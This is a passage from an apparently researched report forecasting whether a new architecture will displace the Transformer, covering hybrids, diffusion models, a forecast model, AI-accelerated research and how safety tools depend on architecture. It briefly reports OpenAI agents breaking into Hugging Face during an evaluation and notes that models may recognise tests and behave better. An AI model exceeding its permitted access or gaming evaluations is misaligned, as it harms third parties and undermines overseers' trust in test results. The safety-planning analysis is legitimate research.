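The study's corrected threshold may also have been too strict and rejected some useful changes. All seven promising modifications that completed training at 3 billion weights beat the baseline there, though only one had passed the threshold at the smaller size. But there was only one baseline run at the larger size, and if it happened to score poorly, all seven would look better than they were. Two of the changes that did badly in the study had also helped in much larger models, according to their inventors.

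Even a careful comparison of loss can miss a failure. One modification replaced softmax, the step that makes attention weights add up to one, with a function that treats each word separately. Its loss was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its average score on twelve tests was 32%, compared with 48% for the baseline.

### When rankings change with scale

The ranking of designs can change as models grow, so a larger test can reverse a small test's result rather than just make it more precise. For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 100 models with about ten architectures, ranging in size from 15 million to 40 billion weights. The best architecture depended on the size. The ordinary Transformer was often not the best at a given size, but it improved most reliably as models grew.

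| Architecture | Loss, smallest version | Loss, about 220 million weights | Loss, about 740 million to 1 billion weights | Loss, largest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 2.50 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

The Evolved Transformer, found by an automated search, led slightly at the smallest size and trailed at the largest. Lightweight convolutions started almost level but barely improved at larger sizes. The sizes in each column don't match exactly, so the small gaps mean little, but this mismatch can't easily explain the results in the last two rows.

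A poorly scaled test can also make a good design look bad. In the same study, a mixture-of-experts model got worse when it grew from 4 billion weights to 30 billion, with its loss rising from 1.56 to 1.62. Tay and colleagues warned readers not to trust that result, because they had scaled the largest version badly. The warning was sensible, since many leading language models now use mixture of experts.

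Performer's later history is similar. Its results in this study were a good reason to doubt linear attention, the family of methods it belongs to, but newer versions of linear attention work much better, particularly in models that keep some ordinary attention. A failure in one of these tests is strong evidence against that version of a design at that size, but weaker evidence against the underlying idea.

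### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

Modern recurrent layers, including state-space models and recent forms of linear attention, keep a memory of fixed size. Gated DeltaNet, a popular version, stores its memory in a table S and updates it for each new word:

$$S_t=\alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right)+\beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

Here k is the word's key, with length one, and v is the value to store under it. The network calculates α, which sets how much of the old memory to keep, and β, which sets how strongly to correct it. Suppose the table returns 10 for some key, the new value is 2, α is 1 and β is 0.75. After the update, it returns 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2, or 4.

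The fixed memory reduces the computation needed for long texts, but it cannot hold everything. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared 72 models and found that they recalled earlier details better when more of their layers used full attention. It recommended three to six recurrent layers for each full-attention layer. Several developers use a ratio of about three to one, including Alibaba in Qwen3-Next and Moonshot in Kimi Linear. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-weight model with the same ratio.

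The best controlled comparison is *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026). It compares Olmo 3, an existing open Transformer with 7 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, with a hybrid that has Gated DeltaNet in place of three-quarters of the attention layers. The model and its training were otherwise largely the same. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text after training on 35% fewer word pieces, and the same score on MMLU, a broad exam, after 49% fewer. Both models use about the same compute per word piece, so the compute-equivalent gains are about 1.5× and 2.0×. At the 24% a year that Patel and Han found for model recipes, they equal two to three years of progress.

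The hybrid also handled long texts better, scoring 76.9 to Olmo 3's 70.9 on a test with 64,000-token inputs when both used the same method to extend their context length. It did slightly worse on two of four tests that the developers had held out.

The evidence on slope is less encouraging. Merrill and colleagues fitted scaling laws to smaller versions and could not distinguish the exponents of the two designs. When they forced the exponents to be equal, the coefficient for training data was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the other design. With an exponent of 0.22, this means the other design needs about 1.8 times as much text as the hybrid for the same reduction in that part of the loss, at any scale. Their more flexible fit predicts savings that grow from 1.3× at 1 billion weights to 1.9× at 70 billion, but most of that range lies beyond the models in the fit. At 10²² FLOP, the error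 range for the predicted difference in loss includes zero.

Theory does not settle the matter either. Merrill and colleagues proved that hybrids can solve some problems, related to running computer code, that neither kind of layer can solve alone. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) analysed a different problem, applying a chain of functions, and found that adding even a huge number of linear-attention layers to a few full-attention layers helps very little. The two results are compatible, and ordinary text probably contains both kinds of problem.

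*On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) also found that a modified linear attention scaled about as well as standard attention in models trained on pictures with captions. It needed less compute on long inputs, but its performance didn't improve faster with scale.

Hybrids have passed the stage at which most of the failures in the table stopped, because several organisations have trained large ones and a fair comparison favours them. So far they appear to offer a useful saving of about 2×, far below the Transformer's estimated gain over the LSTM. They also still contain attention, so it is debatable whether their success would count as displacing the Transformer. The company Subquadratic hopes to go further. Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model*, reported the model's launch on December 2, but the model's efficient reasoning over very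 long inputs is still only a company claim.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a passage whose words are hidden. It predicts the hidden words, keeps the predictions with the highest probability and repeats, so it can write several words at once. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* that open diffusion models generate text about 2.5 times as fast as ordinary language models of similar accuracy, while companies claim up to ten times.

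Their weakness is the cost of training. A widely cited 2025 study found that they need about 16 times as much compute as an ordinary language model to reach the same loss. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models to check this, and found that the gap depends heavily on the method:

| Diffusion method | Compute needed, relative to an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Original design, older way of estimating loss | 17.8× |
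| Original design, exact loss | 12.8× |
| Newer design, blocks of 32 word pieces | 7.8× |
| Newer design, blocks of 8 | 4.6× |
| Newer design, blocks of 4 | 3.0× |

About a third of the gap was therefore due to a measurement error. Much of the remaining improvement came from using smaller blocks, which the model writes one after another. This makes the new designs less like diffusion, because the model writes fewer words at once, and with blocks of one word it would be an ordinary language model.

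The original diffusion design does have a slightly steeper slope, with an exponent of 0.0659 compared with 0.0618. A forecaster who scored only the direction of the difference would count this as a warning sign. Setting the two fitted curves equal shows how little it means:

$$C=\left(\frac{57.87}{40.95}\right)^{1/(0.0659-0.0618)}\approx 10^{37}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is billions of times more compute than anyone has used to train a model. The calculation is very sensitive to rounding, and neither curve is reliable at that scale, but the curves show no sign of crossing early.

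Diffusion could still win where speed matters more than the cost of training. Even then, it might not count as a new architecture, since Wang and colleagues used it to train Transformers. It was similarly unclear whether image diffusion counted as one.

### Models that reason in internal states

Today's reasoning models work through a problem by writing words and reading them back. A model could instead pass its internal numbers through its layers again, without turning them into words. This idea is a current candidate, and the Universal Transformer, one of the failures in the table, used an early form of it by repeating a layer.

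Pathway, a company trying to replace the Transformer, has built a model of this kind with 150 million weights. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, argued in an interview with Lorica (*What Comes After Transformers?*, 2026) that putting every step into words is an inefficient way to reason. She also discussed the model's results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Good results from such a small model would be interesting, but puzzles are a narrow test, and capsule networks also looked good on a narrow test.

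Each layer of a Transformer has its own store of knowledge. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's Mobius combines these into one store that every layer can use, which its designers say also supports internal reasoning. According to *Transformer上限触顶，Mobius能否引发下一代模型架构的革命？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, the laboratory reports that Mobius answers almost four times as fast with no loss of accuracy and achieves similar MMLU scores with 60% of the training data. The data saving is about 1.7×, close to the one for hybrids, but it comes from the designers' own comparison.

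| Candidate, December 2026 | Precursor | Contest win | Steeper slope | Second task | Hardware fit | Replication | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrids | Yes | No | Unclear | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diffusion language models | Yes | No | Barely | Yes | Yes | Speed only | Yes |
| Internal-state reasoning | Claimed | No | – | – | Unclear | No | Yes |

Hybrids and diffusion language models show about the same number of warning signs, but hybrids already save compute, while diffusion models need at least three times as much. Counting signs misses that difference. The lack of contest wins is unsurprising, since a survey cited in the blog post *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* found only Transformers among the top ten models on every major benchmark.

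### New laboratories and the researchers who join them

All three candidates have backing and are gaining more. 字母榜's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, left Google in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI. Two months later, 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) reported that Jerry Tworek, formerly of OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, formerly of Google, had turned to next-generation architectures. Both have said publicly that the Transformer has reached its limit.

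These people are well informed, and some have seen results that their former employers never published. But they also have a reason to sound optimistic in public, because a new laboratory has to attract money and staff. Their moves are evidence that a replacement is worth looking for, but much weaker evidence for any particular design. Hinton was at least as well informed about image recognition when he turned to capsules, which did not replace convolutional networks.

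Some of the new companies are not competing with language models. Accelerated Understanding, founded by Anima Anandkumar and Benedikt Jenik, uses neural operators, which are networks that learn how physical quantities such as heat change across space and time. 凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026) repeats the company's claim that its model can take in five trillion units of data at once, about five million times as many as leading language models, but units of physical data are not comparable with pieces of text. If the design took over physical simulation, a forecaster who counts that as a major field would record a breakthrough, even if language models still used the Transformer.

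Funding can make a breakthrough more likely by paying for tests at full size. Shazeer has warned that an idea that works in small models may fail in the largest ones, and that several good ideas may not work together. Few organisations can afford to test for these problems. But a company that found a better design would have good reasons to keep it secret, and outsiders would then see no precursor, slope or replication. They might see only the hiring and funding, which have been among the least reliable signs.

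## Putting a new architecture into a forecast

A new architecture for language models has roughly an even chance of arriving and spreading within the next five years. If one does, the gain would probably equal a little over a year of ordinary progress. Both figures come from a simple model with uncertain inputs, and the guess about the size of the gain matters about twice as much as the guess about how often breakthroughs arrive. To transform AI within a year, a new architecture would need a gain about ten thousand times larger than the highest central estimate for the Transformer.

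### A model with four inputs

The model works in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by how efficiently a lab uses it. It needs four numbers:

- The rate, λ, is how many breakthroughs arrive per year. The count for language tasks gives 0.17.
- The gain, G, is the new architecture's compute-equivalent gain. Hybrids of attention and recurrence save about 2×, and estimates for the Transformer at 2017 compute run up to about 77×, so 10× is a reasonable middle value.
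- The delay, d, is the time from demonstration to adoption, which has been one or two years.
- The trend, r, is how many times effective compute grows each year without a breakthrough. Training compute has grown about 4.2-fold a year, and better data and model recipes together added about 1.57-fold, which gives 6.6.

Over T years, the average number of extra years of progress from a new architecture is

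$$\text{extra years}=\left(1-e^{-\lambda(T-d)}\right)\times\frac{\ln G}{\ln r}$$

The first part is the chance that a breakthrough arrives early enough to be in general use by the end of the period. The second part converts its gain into years of the existing trend. For the five years to the end of 2031, with a one-year delay:

1. The chance of adoption is 1 − e^(−0.17 × 4), or 49%.
2. A 10× gain is worth 2.30 ÷ 1.89, or 1.2 years of progress.
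3. The average is 0.49 × 1.2, or 0.6 years.

In about half of possible futures no breakthrough arrives, and in the other half AI is a bit more than a year ahead of the trend, so no actual future matches the average. The formula also ignores the chance of a second breakthrough within the five years, which matters little unless the rate of breakthroughs is high.

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values. With a low rate of 0.10, the chance of adoption falls to 33% and the average to 0.4 years. With a high rate of 0.30, they rise to 70% and 0.85 years, though that rate is the count for all four fields and so is rather high for language alone. Tripling the rate roughly doubles both results.

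| Input | Low | Middle | High | Extra years, from low input to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs per year | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.40 to 0.85 |
| Compute-equivalent gain | 2× | 10× | 77× | 0.18 to 1.14 |
| Years from demonstration to adoption | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.70 to 0.49 |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 5.2× | 6.6× | 12.6× | 0.69 to 0.45 |

The forecast depends most on the size of the gain from a new architecture, which is also the input with the worst evidence. A forecaster would learn more from carefully comparing a new design with a well-tuned Transformer than from trying again to settle which historical designs count as breakthroughs.

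The trend matters more if the forecaster wants to know how capable models will be in 2031, instead of how much a new architecture will add. Five years at 5.2× a year multiply effective compute by 3,800, and five years at 12.6× multiply it by 318,000. The difference is a factor of 84, larger than any gain in the table. (The higher trend assumes that efficiency triples each year, and that estimate already includes the Transformer's gain, so it partly counts new architectures twice.)

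This treats the gain as a single step. If the new architecture also has a steeper scaling law, its advantage keeps growing after adoption. The fitted exponents for the LSTM and the Transformer were 0.067 and 0.093, a ratio of 1.39. If a new design's exponent exceeded the Transformer's by the same ratio, progress would be about 39% faster, measured by the compute the Transformer would need to keep up. Two years after adoption, that would have added almost 0.8 years of progress to the initial jump.

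### Whether a worse version comes first

The model assumes that the next breakthrough will resemble past ones. The best-known argument for this is in *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It argues that before anyone builds an AI with some dramatic ability, somebody will usually have built a slightly worse one. The worse version would already be valuable, so people would use it and its effects would be visible. Christiano made this more precise by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

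Byrnes disagrees in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He expects a new paradigm, closer to how the human brain learns, to replace today's language models. He expects it to need little compute and to seem unimpressive until shortly before it far surpasses people, leaving hardly any time for a useful but worse version to serve as a warning.

The record mostly supports Christiano. The Transformer's inventors had a version that only matched the LSTM before they had one that beat it, and diffusion models trailed GANs for years before overtaking them. AlexNet is the hardest case because people who followed only the ImageNet contest saw a jump, even though worse convolutional networks already existed.

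A new design can also come from a neglected line of research without causing a jump in performance. Inventors worked on poor prototypes of the car for years while most people still used horses, and buyers switched when cars became somewhat better for their purposes. If this is typical, the leading design changes abruptly while performance improves gradually, and watching that design for signs of improvement would give little notice of its replacement.

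Small teams with modest budgets found all four breakthroughs, which matches part of Byrnes's scenario. But the Transformer's advantage was modest at first and became very large only when labs used far more compute. Byrnes expects a design that is both cheap to discover and overwhelmingly better from the start, and none of the four was both. With only four cases, though, the true share of breakthroughs that are both could still be as high as 60%.

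### How large a sudden change would have to be

Some people expect several years of modest progress, followed by one architectural idea that within a year produces an AI able to overpower humanity. If the modest period lasts eight years, the final year would have to contain about as much progress as the previous eight combined, so the pace would have to rise about eightfold.

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers changed the pace much less than that. On Epoch AI's chart of language-model results, the slope of the line through the best LSTMs up to 2016 changes by less than a factor of two when Transformers take over. The ratio of the two fitted exponents, which comes from separate experiments, is also below two, at 1.39. For an eightfold change, the new design would need an exponent of about 0.74. Ten times the compute would then remove 82% of the removable loss, compared with 19% for the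 Transformer.

A single large jump could have the same effect as a steeper curve. On the full trend, effective compute grows 6.6× a year, which multiplies it by about 3.6 million over eight years. The highest central estimate of the gain from the Transformer, extrapolated to 2023 compute, is 352×.

The choice of baseline matters here, as it did when measuring the Transformer. Compared only with improvements in model recipes, the Transformer's gain in 2017 equaled 7.5 to 20 years of progress, so the low estimate just misses the eight-year test and the high one easily passes it. But a model's abilities also depend on its compute and data, and compared with the full trend of 6.6× a year, the same gain equaled 0.9 to 2.3 years. The full trend is the better baseline for someone worried about what an AI could do to the world, because an ability has the same effects whichever source of progress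 produced it.

It is wrong, or at least too strong, to object that language models had no reliable scaling laws before the Transformer, and that the Transformer made smooth progress possible. In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu published power-law curves for several kinds of network, including LSTMs that predicted text. The Transformer's curve was better than the LSTMs' curve.

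Steady progress could still have a sudden effect. An AI might become able to do some dangerous task when it passes a threshold, just as aeroplanes could cross the Atlantic once they had enough range. This could happen with or without a new architecture, and we could not tell when from a forecast of effective compute.

### Reasons why AGI might be an exception

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people can. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* asks whether it might arrive more abruptly than other technologies. The review starts from a low base rate, because jumps of more than ten years are rare, and then goes through arguments for treating AGI as a special case. It finds none of them convincing but calls the matter an open question. These four bear most directly on a new architecture:

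| Argument for a jump | Objection in the review | Evidence from past architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm, which somebody could find in a single step | People have discovered many simple things, and large jumps are still rare | The Transformer combined parts that mostly already existed |
| Once one AGI exists, its owner can quickly run many copies | New software usually replaces slightly worse software that is already on many machines | LSTM translation replaced a working phrase-based service |
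| The first system of a new kind may start out very powerful | Any important new ability should also cause a jump on older, broader measures | Early diffusion models were worse than GANs |
| A system that matches people at its weakest skill will be far ahead at others | This happens whenever one process replaces another, and people can use the system for part of a job first | Early neural translators did well on sentences without unusual words before they led overall |

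The review's weakest reply is to the argument in the first row. The reply relies on jumps being rare among inventions in general, and the review concedes that the argument would be strong if intelligence were an unusually simple invention and such inventions tended to cause jumps. Byrnes believes something close to the first condition. Past architectures can't settle the question, since none of them produced an AGI.

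The human brain is also weaker evidence than it first appears that a small change in design can bring an enormous gain in ability. Humans achieve vastly more than other apes after a short stretch of evolution, but AI Impacts objects that evolution was not selecting for physics or engineering. A process that did select for them might well have produced a chimpanzee-sized brain that was only somewhat worse at them than ours. AI researchers do aim at such abilities, so they are more likely to find the intermediate versions.

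The fifth argument is that AI will speed up its own development. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common but very few are fast enough to dominate everything else, and asks for quantitative evidence that this one would be different. There was almost none when AI Impacts wrote its review, but some has appeared since.

### Whether the old rate holds when AI does research

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

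The estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4× when models from other labs are included (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It also depends on unreleased models. With public models alone, one could still argue for a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos model and no lasting change in pace (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

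Outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

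Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' work. Cotra (2026) works through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Effective compute grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each supplied half of the old pace and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
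2. Better algorithms need both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive.
3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. Allowing for that, Cotra's guess for the present is about 10×.

Anthropic's staff informally report about 12×. Such self-reports are weak evidence, and the agreement with Cotra's figure may be luck, since she describes her estimate as very uncertain. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

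It is unclear how much of this applies to inventing architectures. METR measured general capability, which a lab can raise with better data or more reinforcement learning. A new architecture also needs tests at full size, and AI labour can't replace the compute for those. Over the period of the historical count, attendance at the main conference grew sixteenfold, but breakthroughs did not become noticeably more frequent. If that pattern continued, even a tenfold increase in research labour would have little effect on how often breakthroughs arrive.

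It is also unclear whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, possibly less than a year away. Cotra extrapolates to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR observed no bottleneck to a further speed-up, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge whether the cost of full-size tests might become one. Cotra's third step is a reason for caution, because the human workforce can't grow much faster than before and help from AI therefore has to keep increasing just to hold the new pace.

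According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the assessment led many people to shorten their forecasts. Those shorter forecasts rest on the same evidence as the assessment, so they don't independently confirm it.

The four-input model can show what would follow if AI does speed up progress. Suppose overall progress doubles its old pace, so effective compute grows about 44-fold (6.6²) each year. In the last row, breakthroughs also arrive 2.5 times as often, in line with Cotra's range for algorithms in general.

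| Assumption | Chance of adoption by the end of 2031 | Years of progress from one 10× gain | Average extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace, old rate | 49% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Double the pace, old rate | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Double the pace, 2.5 times the rate | 82% | 0.6 | 0.5 |

In the last row, a breakthrough is much more likely but matters slightly less on average, because ordinary progress is already so fast. A forecaster who believes in the acceleration should therefore focus on the trend first. But the calculation assumes that the gain stays at 10×, and AI researchers might find larger gains than human researchers have.

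### The Rush–Frankle wager

The unresolved bet between Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle is a forecast on nearly the same question. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still leads on most benchmarks for language tasks on January 1, 2027. Rush explained his side to Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*. He was interested in S4, an early state-space model, and he had just prepared a talk on how Transformers had changed in five years, where his answer was that nothing important in the core design had changed. He took the bet partly because he was optimistic that a small university group could still come up with something radically different.

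But he already expected to lose. Teams that train very large models have to plan years ahead, so he thought they would avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed. He also described a loop in which chip makers build for the Transformer because it works, which makes it more dominant and alternatives harder to explore. This reasoning was good, and a simple base rate would have left it out. By October 2022, the leading design for language had changed twice in 11 years. With one year allowed for a new design to spread to most tasks, the formula used earlier for counting breakthroughs would have given Frankle a 52% chance of winning.

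Prices for the bet have varied widely across prediction markets. Dividing the negative natural logarithm of a price by the number of years left gives the implied rate of displacement. For example, a price of 72% with 2.2 years left implies a rate of 0.33 ÷ 2.2, or 0.15 a year.

| Forecast | Date | Chance that the Transformer keeps its lead | Implied displacements per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, the wager | October 2024 | 72% | 0.15 |
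| Metaculus, the wager | Late 2025 | 98% | 0.02 |
| Manifold, the wager | August 2025 | 56% | 0.4 |
| Manifold, the wager | April 2026 | 64% | 0.6 |
| Manifold, similar question for the start of 2026 | December 2024 | 68% | 0.4 |

The historical count gives 0.17. Forecasters on Metaculus started close to that and ended far below it, while traders on Manifold stayed far above it. The wording of the two questions doesn't explain the gap, because Manifold's question covers "Transformer-like" models and Metaculus's covers "transformer models", which should if anything make Manifold's price higher.

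Thin trading is a better explanation. Manifold uses play money, and a trader who buys a near-certain outcome has to leave that money in the market for months to earn a small return. Metaculus had only 13 to 19 forecasters on the question, so its 98% also rests on few opinions. The similar Manifold question in the last row, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, climbed from 68% to 97% over the following year as the deadline approached and nothing replaced the Transformer. Much of a rise like that comes from time passing and doesn't mean that traders learned anything about architectures. One trader in the wager market did abandon a bet against the Transformer for a substantive reason, expecting researchers to largely give up searching for architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead.

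### How the wording decides the case of hybrids

Hybrid architectures are the most likely cause of a dispute. The table shows how the rules of five forecasting questions apply to a leading model with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every standard attention layer.

| Question | Rule | Is the hybrid still a Transformer? |
|---|---|---|
| The wager | "Transformer-like" | Probably, but the two bettors would have to agree |
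| Leading language model at the start of 2026 | It stops being one only if it differs as much as Transformers did from recurrent networks | Yes |
| Transformers lose their dominance by the end of 2027 | Hybrids with Transformer components don't count as a loss | Yes |
| Design of the first AGI | Attention, including linear attention, does most of the mixing between words | Yes if Gated DeltaNet counts as linear attention, otherwise no |
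| New frontier architecture by the end of 2026 | A "significant fusion" with other components counts as new, if the model is also clearly better | No |

The fourth rule, from Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, looks the most exact, but it still depends on how people classify Gated DeltaNet layers, which belong to the linear-attention family and also work as a recurrent memory. A trader in Manifold's new-architecture market mentions a clearer case, NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, which replaces 92% of its attention layers with a type of state-space layer. It would hardly count as a Transformer under a majority rule, but it would count as one under the third rule because some attention remains.

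Prediction market prices vary with how the question defines a new architecture, although the markets are tiny. Manifold had a 15% chance that Transformers lose their dominance by the end of 2027, with hybrids excluded. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* gave only a 63% chance that the single best model would be "transformer-like" on almost the same date. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, which had the most generous definition of a new design, was priced at 46% in August 2025, and a trader was buying at 22% in spring 2026. Averaging these prices would combine answers to different questions.

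A trader who asked Rush reported that he still counts a mixture-of-experts model as a Transformer if its experts are Transformers. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* states that over 60% of the frontier models released in 2025 used mixture of experts, so the opposite ruling might have won Rush the bet. Rush told Potts that he was not sure whether diffusion models built from Transformer blocks count, and that he would have to discuss them with Frankle.

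As of December 5, 2026, the wager is still open. It comes due on January 1, and Metaculus plans to resolve its version the next day. At 0.17 displacements a year, the chance of one in the remaining 27 days is about 1%, and no design outside the Transformer family is close to leading on most benchmarks. Frankle will almost certainly win unless the bettors decide that a hybrid isn't "Transformer-like". They may not be able to tell whether a leading model is a hybrid, because the companies with the strongest models don't publish their full designs.

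## Planning safety work around the likely warning time

A safety team outside the leading laboratories could get about a year and a half of notice before anyone puts a new architecture to use, or none, depending mostly on whether the inventors publish. Behavioural tests would work on the new models straight away, and many tools for studying a network's internals would need only modest changes. Reading a model's written reasoning is the method most likely to fail outright.

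### Five stages and who can see them

For a forecaster, warning time ends when most leading systems use the new design. A safety team has to be ready earlier, when a laboratory first runs a model with that design on real tasks, because a model can do damage before any customer has it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

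| Stage | Who can see it | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Idea in print | Anyone | The design, among hundreds of others |
| Proof at small scale | Specialists if the inventors publish, otherwise only their colleagues | Whether it beats a well-tuned rival in small models |
| Large training run | Staff, and to some extent chip and cloud suppliers | Staff see the loss, suppliers only how many chips are busy |
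| Internal use | Staff and invited evaluators | What the model can do, and perhaps how it works |
| Release | Everyone | How the model behaves, but the design only if the company reveals it |

A laboratory that keeps its idea secret hides the first two stages from outsiders, who can't rely on the third for warning either. In *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*, 龙 quotes a June 2026 essay in which Anthropic warned that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic added that the incentive to cheat on a pause is very large, because whoever continues may take the lead. Even a supplier that noticed a large run would learn little about the architecture, since most designs use the chips mainly for the same kind of multiplication.

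### What outsiders did not know in 2026

OpenAI's loss data show how long this kind of knowledge can stay private. Cotra and Denain date the break in the curve to February 2026, and OpenAI published the numbers nine months later, on November 22. Staff could have seen the first signs before February, because laboratories measure loss while a model is training.

Probably no one at OpenAI had known about a *trend* for as long as nine months, though. The first model below the old line could have been a fluke, and a convincing case would have required two or three more. Outsiders didn't have even that early evidence. Raschka, who follows language-model design closely, was relieved when the chart appeared that a closed laboratory had "finally" released some information on the subject. Pachocki admits that OpenAI hesitated to publish because the figures show competitors where it stands, and that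 it went ahead because shared safety measures had become urgent. A company that had just found a better architecture would have a much stronger reason to hesitate.

Anthropic's reply revealed a similar gap at the internal-use stage. Its charts include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The August model was therefore at least three months old when the public learned of it on December 4. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Neither company's charts show whether any of these models has a new architecture.

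A few outsiders may have known more. METR had studied Anthropic's internal data that autumn, and Mowshowitz quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report contained Anthropic's loss figures, though he says he has no inside information. If he is right, some evaluators had the numbers weeks before the public did but could not share them with the people who build safety tools.

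### Two timetables

Suppose a safety team needs 18 months to rebuild its tools for a new design once it knows the details. The two timetables below are invented and start with an idea for a new design in January 2027.

| Stage | Generous timetable | Pessimistic timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | January 2027, published | January 2027, inside one laboratory |
| Proof at small scale | January 2029, published | April 2027, unpublished |
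| Large training run starts | January 2030 | July 2027 |
| Internal use | July 2030 | October 2027 |
| Release | October 2030 | February 2028 |

On the generous timetable, an outside team that starts work at the small-scale proof finishes in July 2030, just as internal use begins. To start that early, it has to pick this design out of all the others that look good in small models. A team that waits for the large run finishes a year after internal use begins.

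On the pessimistic timetable, even the laboratory's own safety team won't have new tools in time. If its colleagues tell it about the small-scale proof in April 2027, it will finish them in October 2028, a year after internal use begins. Outsiders who learn the design at release will finish in August 2029. They can't start if the laboratory releases the model without describing its design, as the companies with the strongest models now do.

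The historical record looks more like the generous timetable, because the core ideas of all four breakthroughs were in print at least three years before those breakthroughs took over. But the Transformer's inventors got strong evidence that it worked only a few months before they published, at a time when Google published most such research. AI systems that run experiments could also shorten the gap between an idea and a demonstration that it works.

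The earlier model gave a 49% chance that a new language architecture arrives and spreads by the end of 2031. If half of such cases came with less warning than the tools require, a team that planned to wait for a clear sign would have about a 25% chance of being unprepared. The half is only a guess, but the risk would be too high to ignore even if the true share were much lower.

### Which safety methods depend on the architecture

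| Method | What it requires from the network | After a switch to recurrent layers | After a switch to reasoning in internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Inputs and outputs | Works | Works |
| Probes and steering | Internal numbers that stand for recognisable things | Mostly works after retraining | Unclear |
| Tools that follow attention | Attention layers | Needs redesign | Works only on any attention that remains |
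| Reading written reasoning | Reasoning in words | Works | Fails |

Behavioural tests, such as asking a model to help with an attack or giving it a chance to cheat, barely depend on the model's architecture. The main exception would be a design that keeps learning after release, because test results from March might not apply to the same model in June. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as loss falls, so the methods that best survive a change of architecture may be getting weaker anyway.

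Interpretability means studying a network's internal numbers to find out how it reaches its answers. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that learns to read something from those numbers, such as whether the model treats a statement as true. Steering adds a chosen pattern to the numbers to change the model's behaviour. Researchers developed most current versions of both methods on Transformers, but neither method needs the Transformer's attention mechanism.

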